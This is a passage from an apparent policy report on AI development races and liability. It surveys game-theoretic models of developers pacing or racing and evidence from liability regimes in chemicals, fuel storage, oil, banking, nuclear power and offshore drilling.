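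A large slowdown by one developer reduces the danger substantially, but most of it remains. If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the other developers voluntarily promised to make the same cut, they would gain by breaking that promise, because the contest would still reward speed.

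Complete openness would do much more. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, and the developer would weigh all the resulting danger against all the resulting delay in the same proportion. Gan shows that developers would then slow to the pace set by the common rule. Openness would achieve less in practice because developers could publish late or keep some research private. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

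### When restraint can hold without a regulator

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two selfish firms could sustain pacing, which means holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match. Each firm can change its speed at any time and can see what the other has done. The maximum speed is 1, and safety work advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety work has reached. Above that level, either firm's technology could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

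A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises, so when both advance at full speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β. The firms discount future profits at rate r. Suppose they start level with each other and with safety work, and that the hazard rate is a constant λ once they move ahead of safety work.

If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no risk. For each dollar of current profit, pacing is worth

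1 / [r − g(α − β)].

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of the future in the same way as a higher discount rate. Racing is worth

1 / [r + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the profit growth it gives up. When the hazard depends on how far development is ahead of safety work, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

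In one of their numerical cases, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and r is 3. The effective hazard is 0.9, above the 0.5 that the condition requires. Pacing is worth 0.40 and racing about 0.34, so both firms prefer to pace. They can keep pacing without a contract if each expects a race to start once either firm stops.

Racing can still be an equilibrium, though, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour alone. It stops being one only when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this case. For example, a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races could avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to the pace of safety work, but it would give up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress would reduce its profits either way. In the numerical case, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again ends up slightly worse off than one that races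 throughout.

So when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, two firms in the same situation could settle into either a safe pace or a dangerous race, depending on what they expect of each other. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage that one firm's progress does to the other's profits. If β were zero, the firms would race only when racing was better for both of them.

Faster safety work and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. It is harder to sustain if the firms start too far ahead of safety work, because they would have to wait a long time while the danger continued. The model also assumes that the firms know how dangerous the technology is and how far safety work has advanced. Nobody can say either with confidence about real AI.

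Secrecy can undermine pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's new model only when it is deployed, some time after development. During that lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't quickly undo. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the firms are ahead of safety work, and the other numbers are as before, the firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 0.6 units of time. In that time, a firm that cheats could develop a model that would raise its profits by about 84%. An independent evaluator working inside each firm could help by revealing progress before deployment.

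### Stopping first and trusting a rival

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk catastrophe by developing more advanced technology but can safely use what already exists. A firm that stops developing can't start again, but it keeps earning profits. The risk ends once both firms have stopped.

Taking its rival's technology as fixed, a firm should continue as long as a little more progress would raise its profits by a larger proportion than the hazard would reduce its expected future profits. If progress raises its profits at rate α, it continues until the hazard reaches α. Two firms that could make a binding agreement would stop sooner, when the hazard reached α − β, because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits at rate β.

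For example, let α be 0.5 and β be 0.25. Two firms acting together would stop when the hazard reached 0.25, but competing firms would continue until it reached 0.5. If the hazard doubled every year, competition would add one year of development. The competing firms would go no further as long as each could see immediately when the other stopped, because a firm that stopped at 0.5 would know that its rival would see this and stop too.

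When detection is slow, a firm loses more by stopping first, because it falls behind while its rival continues and the danger lasts until the rival finds out. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens, although they could also settle on stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, with a constant hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, endless racing can sustain itself only if detection takes more than 15 units of time on average, whereas a race would be expected to end in disaster after one. Shorter delays can't sustain endless racing in this example because the safe profits after both firms stop are worth so much more than racing. Even then, each firm would rather stop second, which can prolong the race.

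Distrust can also keep firms racing if each fears that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, both firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection can make cooperation harder at moderate levels of trust. Two firms might agree to stop on the same date, but if detection is fast, each will be tempted to continue briefly to check that the other has stopped. Faster detection also makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping together no longer works once the average detection time falls below about 2.3 units, but stopping first isn't worthwhile until it falls below about 0.6, so neither way of cooperating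 works between those values.

### What paying for harm would change

Making developers pay for the harm they cause reduces how much risk they shift onto others, but it does not by itself remove the contest to be first. Suppose each developer in Gan's model had to bear all the hazard that its research creates for the other two. If full speed carries a 75% chance of disaster, this would reduce the chance to 33%, still far above the 6% under a common rule. If full speed carries a 25% chance, it would reduce the chance to about 8%, a larger reduction than removing the contest alone would achieve. Liability is therefore a better substitute for a common rule when the technology is less dangerous.

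A large enough charge could outweigh the incentive to be first, even though the contest would remain. Gan's formula implies that each developer would slow to the pace of the common rule if it had to count a loss about eleven times as large as the three developers' combined loss. The public's losses in a catastrophe could easily be that large. But the developers would have to pay in advance, for example through an insurance premium or a tax that rose with the danger, because a court could not collect the money after a catastrophe.

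The model of two firms that can pace or race shows why a moderate charge might not be enough. If the effective hazard in the earlier numerical case were only 0.3, both firms would earn more by racing than by pacing, so neither would want a common rule, even if strangers would suffer terribly in a disaster. A charge that made them treat the hazard as twice as large, or 0.6, would make them prefer to pace together, but they could still end up racing because each expected the other to. To rule out racing, the charge would have to make them treat the hazard as more than 3.3 times as large.

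A charge and a common rule could therefore work together. The charge would give the firms a reason to want a slower pace, and the rule would assure each firm that its rival would slow down too. If the effective hazard were already 0.9, the firms would want a slower pace even without a charge, and they might need only the assurance.

### Which information helps

These models seem to disagree about whether transparency makes a race safer because they differ in what teams can see. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a level of safety once, without being able to respond to what the others choose. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety, and the two have no way to agree not to.

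In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms can see a rival speeding up and respond, so quicker information about progress makes cheating less profitable. Being able to see when a rival has stopped also helps a firm deciding whether to stop first, but it can tempt firms that had planned to stop together to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

Publishing research findings goes further than any of this, because it gives rivals the progress itself. In Gan's model, that removes the reward for getting ahead. But publishing could backfire if the findings mainly helped a developer outside the agreement catch up, since a closer race makes teams cut safety in the model of Armstrong and his colleagues.

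An insurer or court can examine a developer's safety tests to judge how careful it has been, without telling rivals how to build a better model. That helps with moral hazard, but to sustain an agreed pace, developers also need prompt evidence of how fast their rivals are going. An inspector could confirm that a developer had kept to the agreed pace without revealing how far ahead or behind it was.

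## What happened when the payer changed: natural experiments in oil, chemicals, fuel storage and banking

Natural experiments can test parts of this theory. When a change in law affects only some firms, the others show roughly what would have happened without it. Most of the useful evidence comes from chemical plants, filling stations, oil wells and banks.

When firms have to pay more for accidents, the number of accidents can fall because firms take more care or because firms that can't afford the new costs close. The difference matters because a closure also ends whatever useful work the firm was doing.

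### Chemical plants whose parents gained protection

A parent company usually risks only the money it has invested in a subsidiary. But in the 1990s, some American appeals courts were more willing than others to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. The Supreme Court overruled those courts in 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which gave parent companies in those courts' regions stronger protection from this liability.

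*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares subsidiaries whose parents gained liability protection with subsidiaries whose parents did not. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% in the first group relative to the second. Plants in the first group also spent less on equipment to reduce pollution. The paper finds no evidence that they produced more or that parents moved production between plants, so the extra pollution seems to come from less care.

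Subsidiaries with weaker finances drove the increase. Shavell's model of a firm with limited assets predicts this, because the parent's wealth matters most when the subsidiary can't pay for its own cleanup. Investors seem to have valued the protection. In a 2018 draft by Akey and Appel, shares in the parents most exposed to the ruling gained over 1% more than expected. The draft's estimate of the rise in emissions was 10%, so the size of the estimate depends somewhat on the method.

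The study's main weakness is that its findings depend on one ruling and one division of the country. If something else made plants in the affected regions dirtier after 1998, that would look like an effect of the ruling. The study also measures emissions rather than disasters, and a firm that neglects its filters might still work hard to prevent an explosion.

A 2008 court decision involving Apex Oil moved liability in the opposite direction. It made it harder for firms to escape some cleanup costs through bankruptcy, which left their creditors exposed to those costs. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), lenders then charged the affected firms more, and firms close to bankruptcy reduced their emissions of the chemicals concerned. This fall in pollution after lenders had more to lose makes it less likely that the earlier rise, when owners had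 less to lose, was due to a coincidence in 1998.

### Fuel tanks with the same cover at a different price

In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them filling stations, to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Fuel taxes paid for most of the cost, and owners paid a small flat fee, typically $100 a year for each tank, however old or corroded it was.

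The funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In one large insurer's 2004 price list, the annual premium ran from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. These premiums could lead a station to replace its tanks sooner. A station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them this year instead of next, and bringing the work forward would cost roughly $2,700, mostly in interest. Under a state fund, the owner would bear the same cost but save nothing on premiums, so waiting would be cheaper.

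*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares leaks before and after the switch, using records of about 236,000 tanks in the three states. Between 1990–94 and 1996–2003, average annual leaks per 100 facilities fell from 6.51 to 2.56 in Michigan and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois. Michigan's fall was larger by 1.53 leaks, or 23% of its original rate. Over eight years, that difference amounts to more than 3,000 avoided leaks and about $400 million in saved cleanup costs, before subtracting what owners spent on better tanks.

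Owners had insurance before and after the change, so the study measures the effect of pricing by risk rather than the effect of being insured. It also avoids a common problem in insurance studies, that careful and careless customers choose different policies. State cover was so cheap that nearly every owner took it where it was available, and Michigan's owners moved to private insurers because they had to.

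Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks than its neighbours, which weakens the comparison because it had more room to improve. Federal rules also required owners everywhere to protect or replace old steel tanks by the end of 1998, which might have helped Michigan most even without the change in insurance. Michigan's leaks also fell further in proportion, by 61% compared with 46% in Illinois, but that doesn't fully remove the doubt. Yin and colleagues wanted the study repeated in the nine other states that later closed their funds.

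Private insurance also gave owners a new reason to hide leaks, since a reported leak raised the next premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues could not rule out hiding, but they think it was rare because owners who hid leaks risked fines of $11,000 a day and losing their insurance.

A state fund could have made owners take care by refusing to pay those who broke the technical rules. William Foskett, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told the researchers that administrators were reluctant to do this because owners and legislators thought of cleanup money as an entitlement, and because refusing it would have left the pollution in the ground. Any government that promises to compensate victims of a disaster will face the same difficulty.

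Fines are not an easy substitute either, since small tank owners can escape them through bankruptcy, as Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011).

### More care, or fewer careless firms

The table uses fuel-tank records to show how much of Michigan's fall in annual leaks per 100 facilities came from facilities that stayed open and how much came from those that closed.

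| Facilities | Fall in Michigan | Fall in Illinois | Michigan's extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open throughout 1990–2003 | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Closed by 2004 | 2.70 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| New, or history unknown | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| All | 3.95 | 2.42 | 1.53 |

About half of the extra fall came from facilities that stayed open. Nobody collected records of their maintenance or equipment, so the evidence of greater care is indirect. Compared with similar facilities in Illinois, their leaks fell by more and they took more old tanks out of service.

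The other half came from facilities that closed. The share of facilities in operation fell by about the same amount in both states from 1990 to 2003, by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leakier and closed sooner. Premiums probably helped determine which facilities closed. In 1997, one insurer would have charged $1,320 a year to cover a typical new three-tank system and $5,610 to cover one from 1975 with no protection against corrosion. Another refused to cover the older system at all. Closures explain more of Michigan's improvement when the comparison is with Indiana, though Indiana's records are poorer.

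Oil producers in Texas could avoid paying for damage by going out of business. A firm that fails without plugging its wells leaves them as "orphans", with no known owner who could pay for the work. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, which makes an outside party responsible for part of the bill if the producer doesn't pay. Bond premiums depended on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to an American Economic Association summary of research on the law.

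Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studies the effects of this bond requirement. It took effect when each firm renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had already assigned the renewal months, so during that year some firms had to have bonds before otherwise similar firms did.

Many small firms left. In the year of the change, the share of all producers going out of business rose by about five to seven percentage points, from a base of around 10%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Among firms that had been producing since before 1997, 28.3% of the smallest fifth left that year, up from 16.5% the year before. The rate for the largest fifth hardly changed, rising from 7.0% to 7.1%.

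Most oil production continued. The smallest 80% of firms cut their output by about 5% when they became subject to the requirement, but output did not drop measurably at licence renewal in the years before or after. Small firms sold many of their leases, and most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower suggests that this production may have done more harm than good.

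After the requirement, firms that went out of business also orphaned fewer wells, about 0.025 for each lease they operated, down from about 0.08. The total number of newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to about three. Boomhower compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such change, as a check. The share of departing firms that orphaned any wells fell by 4.6 percentage points more in Texas, close to the estimate from Texas alone, but the comparison is rough because few Louisiana firms left in those years.

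This improvement reflects both selection and greater care. A firm that could get a bond was probably in better shape than one that couldn't, and so less likely to abandon its wells when it closed. The bond may also have made some owners plug wells they would otherwise have left. It is unclear from the study how much each contributed.

The evidence on accidents is weaker than the evidence on exit. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. But these estimates start the "after" period in June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, at least nine months before firms needed bonds. Some firms may have improved early to get a better premium. Blowouts are also rare, and Boomhower could not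 reliably match them to individual firms, so it is unclear whether the same firms became safer or safer firms took over the drilling.

### Passing the bill to someone else

More than twenty years later, orphan wells are still a large problem in Texas, where regulators count more than 10,000 of them (Mother Jones, 2025). The bond may be too small. According to Oil & Gas Watch, the state set the amounts in the early 1990s, and they fall far short of the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well today.

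Owners can also sell a well before the bill arrives. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that American wells change hands often, especially low-revenue wells, which are particularly likely to go to lower-revenue firms. The data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (2026).

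After a sale, the wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged, as one would expect if large firms were handing their cleanup costs to firms that could go bankrupt. There may also be innocent reasons for the sales and the delays in plugging. Small firms may be able to run nearly exhausted wells more cheaply than large firms, and buyers may choose wells that they expect to keep running for longer, which would delay plugging even if no one was trying to avoid it.

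The Texas bond had pushed leases in the other direction, towards larger firms, by making small firms pay for a risk that had previously cost them little. If the required cover doesn't keep up with the possible loss, small firms regain the advantage of being unable to pay for it.

### Bank guarantees and expected bailouts

Banks are a harder case, because a government guarantee has two opposite effects on risk-taking. It protects the bank's lenders, who then have less reason to charge more when the bank takes risks. It also lets the bank borrow cheaply, which makes its future profits more valuable and gives it more to lose by failing. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler point out in a VoxEU column that theory alone can't determine which effect is stronger.

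In 2001, a lawsuit led to the removal of government guarantees from Germany's savings banks. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compares those banks with other German banks that never had the guarantee, using data from 1996 to 2006. The savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, and the other banks showed no such change.

The effects were fairly large in the 2010 version of the paper. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, rose by 7.5%. The average loan shrank by 17.2%, and the remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest. Here the banks stayed in business and their weakest customers had to leave. Some of those customers may have been good risks at the right price, so the figures show that the banks took less risk, but not that the economy was better off.

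The savings banks also relied less on debt whose price responds to risk. That weakens the pressure the reform was supposed to create, because a bank's borrowing costs rise less with its risk when its lenders don't monitor it.

The paper *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same reform, finding that savings banks took more risk afterwards. It attributes the rise in their borrowing costs to trouble at the Landesbanken, the large regional banks to which they had close ties, rather than to lenders starting to judge each savings bank on its own risks. Higher costs reduced the value of the savings banks' future profits, so they had less to lose from a gamble. Christa Hainz, an economist at Germany's ifo Institute, describes a similar loss of value at the Landesbanken, which could keep issuing guaranteed bonds for four years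 after the authorities announced the reform.

The comparison with unguaranteed banks strengthens the study by Gropp and colleagues, but it can't show which effect would dominate elsewhere. A healthy bank that loses its guarantee may become more careful, while one that also loses most of its profits may gamble, like the failing firm that Jensen and Meckling described.

Dam and Koetter's *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012) studies expected rescues rather than formal guarantees, using all recorded rescues and failures of distressed German banks from 1995 to 2006. Weak banks have more reason to expect a rescue, so comparing banks that expected one with banks that didn't would not show whether the expectation itself made banks riskier. Dam and Koetter therefore used regional political conditions that affected the chance of a rescue but, they argue, had no direct effect on how risky a bank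 was.

They estimate that a two-standard-deviation increase in bailout expectations, a large but not extreme difference between banks, raises the probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. The estimate relies on a statistical model to infer expectations that nobody observed directly, and it assumes that politics affects risk only through rescues. Local politicians sit on the boards of many German savings banks, so they might have influenced lending as well. An earlier version, Dam and Koetter (2011), *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, estimated a rise from 6.2% to 9.9%.

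The earlier version also found that official warnings did not reduce banks' risk-taking and that penalties reduced it a little. Only action aimed directly at a bank's managers, who may not bear its losses themselves, made a clear difference.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Outside banking, there is good evidence that firms take more care when they bear more of the losses they might cause. Chemical plants polluted more when their parent companies had less to lose, and fuel tanks leaked less when owners paid for their own risk. Texas oil producers orphaned fewer wells once they needed a bond to operate. It would be surprising if AI developers didn't respond to such incentives at all.

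How strongly they would respond is uncertain. Michigan had well over 1,500 fuel leaks a year in the early 1990s, most of them similar and confined to one site and its surroundings. Insurers could learn from these leaks that old single-walled tanks were dangerous, and they could see what kind of tank a station had. No insurer has a record of AI catastrophes that would show which systems are dangerous. It would have to rely on test results and expert opinion, and a developer might then spend its money on whatever improved the test results.

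Insurance could also easily cover a typical leak, which cost $125,000 to clean up, an eighth of the cover that owners had to carry. An AI disaster could cause trillions of dollars in damage, far more than the policy would cover, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the damage above its limit.

Closures would also have a different effect in AI than in Texas, where leases moved from firms that couldn't pay for damage to firms that could. A compulsory bond might drive small AI developers out of business too, but even the largest could not pay for a global disaster. Having fewer competitors could still make the race less dangerous, as in Gan's model, but not because the remaining developers could pay for the damage.

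An AI developer could try to escape the cost as oil companies seem to do, for example by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. The chemical-plant study suggests that this would reduce care, so a liability rule would need to reach the parent company. The evidence from German banks also suggests that a struggling developer might gamble on a breakthrough if a new liability wiped out most of its expected profits.

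None of these industries had a comparable race to be first. A filling station that spent a month replacing its tanks lost a month of sales, but it didn't give a rival permanent control of the fuel market. A developer that expects to lose the lead if it delays by a month may respond much less to the same financial penalty. Even if Michigan's 23% reduction applied to such developers, a 5% chance of disaster would still be almost 4%.

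## Case histories: nuclear power, offshore oil and programmes run by states

Reactor meltdowns and major blowouts, unlike fuel leaks and bad loans, are too rare to study statistically, so most of the evidence about them comes from case histories. These can show who made the decisions that led to a disaster, who paid for the damage and what changed afterwards.

Disasters are a selected sample, because few people study firms that neglected maintenance and had no accident. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, lists 79 losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009, none of which caused a major spill. Investigators who start from a disaster will almost always find that someone had saved money beforehand, but they might find the same at many firms that had no disaster. The case for moral hazard is stronger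 if the people in charge knew about the danger and expected others to bear the losses.

### Who pays for an American nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays when a nuclear accident in the United States harms the public. Congress passed it because utilities and reactor suppliers seemed unlikely to enter the business unless their liability was limited. The table shows the current arrangement, with figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

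| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Commercial insurers | The first $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, about $0.75 billion in all |
| Above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

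Site insurance works much like any other liability policy. In 2025, the owner of a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million. The policy has a lifetime limit of $500 million for each site, according to American Nuclear Insurers, the group of companies that sells it.

The industry pool is more unusual because it holds no money until an accident happens. If the damage exceeds the site insurance, every owner pays a "retrospective premium" for each of its reactors, wherever the accident was. An owner pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so paying the full premium would take about seven years. This protects owners from a sudden bill but could delay compensation for victims.

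In return for the cap, owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims would have much less to prove. Victims have few other sources of compensation, since every ordinary property and liability policy in the country excludes nuclear accidents.

The pool spreads the cost of an accident at any plant across all reactor owners. If a company with one reactor caused $16.3 billion of damage to the public, it would pay about $166 million, or 1%, the same as if the accident had happened at another company's plant. The pool therefore does little to make a company more careful with its own reactor, although the company would also have reason to avoid losing the reactor itself, which could be worth billions. The pool gives the company a stronger reason to care how other companies run the other 94 reactors.

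Very small reactors are outside the pool. NuScale, an American company, has designed a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, for a total of 462 megawatts. Under current rules, its owner would need at most $74 million of liability insurance for the whole plant, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to a cap of $560 million. The owner of a single 462-megawatt reactor would need $500 million of insurance and would also owe a share of the pool. Small reactors may well be safer, but the rule depends on the size of each unit, so an owner can reduce its exposure by dividing the same capacity among smaller reactors.

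### How large is the subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap on liability an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the Act assures victims of money that they might get later, or not at all, from ordinary lawsuits.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules then in force. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office suggested about $600,000.

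A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the cap would leave about $84 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 per reactor per year, the uncovered damage averages $840,000 per reactor per year, and if the chance is one in 10,000, it averages $8.4 million. No American accident since 1957 has cost more than the site insurance would cover, so the American record can't be used to tell which probability is closer.

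Even a precise estimate of the subsidy would not show how much it discourages care. If the government charged every owner a flat $840,000 a year, the subsidy would disappear, but owners would have no more incentive to be careful than Michigan's fuel-tank owners had when they paid a flat fee.

Removing the cap might also change less than critics expect. Many owners could not pay $16.3 billion by themselves, let alone $100 billion. Without the pool, they would be judgment-proof above a lower figure, and victims could end up with less. The cap matters most for a large, wealthy owner, which could otherwise lose far more than its share of the pool.

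### Three Mile Island and the inspectors it produced

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar fault had occurred at a plant in Ohio about eighteen months earlier, but the warnings engineers wrote afterwards never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

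Moral hazard explains this accident poorly. The owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months. The operators did not understand what the reactor was doing, and nobody had passed on to them what the industry already knew, so they were not knowingly taking a risk at the public's expense.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they advanced living expenses to evacuated families during the emergency and asked for any unspent money back, and families returned several thousand dollars. Cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion, and the owner needed help from its customers, other utilities and the government. The Commission now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage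 at each site, so that an owner can afford to make a wrecked reactor safe.

The largest change was that operators began to inspect one another. In December 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. *Changing Business as Usual* describes its inspections around 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each site and several more weeks analysing what they found. The team included permanent inspectors and nuclear staff on loan from other companies, who knew what a badly run plant looked like.

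INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough for a shutdown. Once a year, its president read out the grades to the chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Other companies might then lend staff to the plant.

These grades also affected what owners paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual insurer, so the firms it covers own it and share one another's losses. It insures the plants themselves against damage and is the only provider of the site insurance that the Commission requires. It could see INPO's grades and charged lower premiums for the best plants. No company ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

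The insurer therefore relied on direct evidence of care, as it should under Holmström's theory. It insured only the owners' property, but many of the precautions that prevent a meltdown also protect the neighbours' property. It had less reason to check precautions that matter only off-site, such as evacuation plans.

Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much influence INPO could have. Starting in 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. Their concerns led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to order a shutdown, and an industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening. By 1988, several of the owner's top executives had lost their jobs.

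American plants have improved since the 1980s and now have far fewer emergency shutdowns, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. The regulator, the plants and the training all changed over the same years, and no similar plants operated without INPO for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the regulator had improved less than it claimed and that some high-priority safety issues were still open after nearly twenty years.

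INPO also had an advantage that would be hard to copy, in that American utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies. A company could help a badly run plant in another state without losing customers to it. The utilities also shared the political risk, because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. After 2010, oil companies objected to a similar body, partly because they feared that inspectors from rival firms would see their trade secrets. Anyone who proposes to copy nuclear insurance for AI faces the same problem.

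### Fukushima

When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan had no cap on the liability of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). But TEPCO had to carry only ¥120 billion (then about $1.5 billion) of insurance or similar security for the site. Damages to the public have since passed $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. American law would cap liability at $47.8 billion for an accident involving three reactors at one site.

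TEPCO could not have paid that much and stayed in business. The Japanese government created a fund that gave it the money for compensation, and in 2012 put another ¥1 trillion into the company and took majority control. TEPCO and the other nuclear operators are supposed to repay the fund over several decades. The other operators are therefore paying for an accident at someone else's plant, as American owners would under Price-Anderson, but Japan made the rule after the accident and they had never agreed to it. Much of the money will ultimately come from electricity bills.

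The rescue allowed TEPCO to keep compensating victims, but it also protected investors. Shareholders lost most of their money but kept their shares, and the banks that had lent to TEPCO did not have to write off their loans. If TEPCO had gone through an ordinary bankruptcy, its lenders would probably have lost a great deal, and lenders to other utilities would have had more reason to ask about tsunami risk.

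Among nuclear accidents, Fukushima offers the strongest case for moral hazard, though not a conclusive one. In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, which was built about ten metres above the sea. Executives asked for further study and did not build new defences. They knew of the warning, delay saved money, and others paid most of the cost of the accident. But the executives may have thought the calculation too speculative to act on. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, far more than they could pay, but in 2025 a higher court overturned the order, ruling that they could not have foreseen such a disaster. There is no good evidence that they delayed because they expected a rescue.

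In 2012 Japan set up a more independent nuclear regulator with tougher standards. By May of that year, every Japanese reactor had stopped, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong. The shutdown was a far heavier penalty for the rest of the industry than its payments into the fund. An industry that expected such a shutdown might have wanted a body like INPO beforehand.

### What BP paid for Deepwater Horizon

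On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosions killed eleven workers, and oil poured into the Gulf for 87 days.

At the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, American law limited an offshore operator's liability for damages, such as fishermen's lost income, to $75 million. The cap did not apply to the cost of removing the oil, to fines or to damages under state law. Claims Journal (2016) reported that BP put its total cost at $61.6 billion. That total, over 800 times the cap, includes costs the cap did not cover, such as a federal pollution penalty of $5.5 billion.

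BP told a court in October 2010 that it would waive the liability cap, according to Claims Journal (2010). By then it had set up a $20 billion compensation fund under pressure from the Obama administration. BP probably gave up less than it seemed to, because the cap does not protect a grossly negligent company. The United States later proved at trial that BP had been grossly negligent, according to the Department of the Interior's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*.

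BP expected tax deductions to reduce its cost from $61.6 billion to $44 billion, so taxpayers covered more than a quarter of the total. Shareholders still bore a huge loss, and BP's shares fell by about half in the weeks after the blowout. The case suggests that the prospect of paying for an accident is not enough to make a company careful.

The decisions on the rig look more like ignorance and poor management than a plan to make the public pay for an accident. BP operated the well, and two contractors worked on it: Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement to seal the well. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, people at all three companies made choices that saved time and money without fully understanding the danger. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, but its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without making sure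 the mixture was stable. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of the crew had said that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

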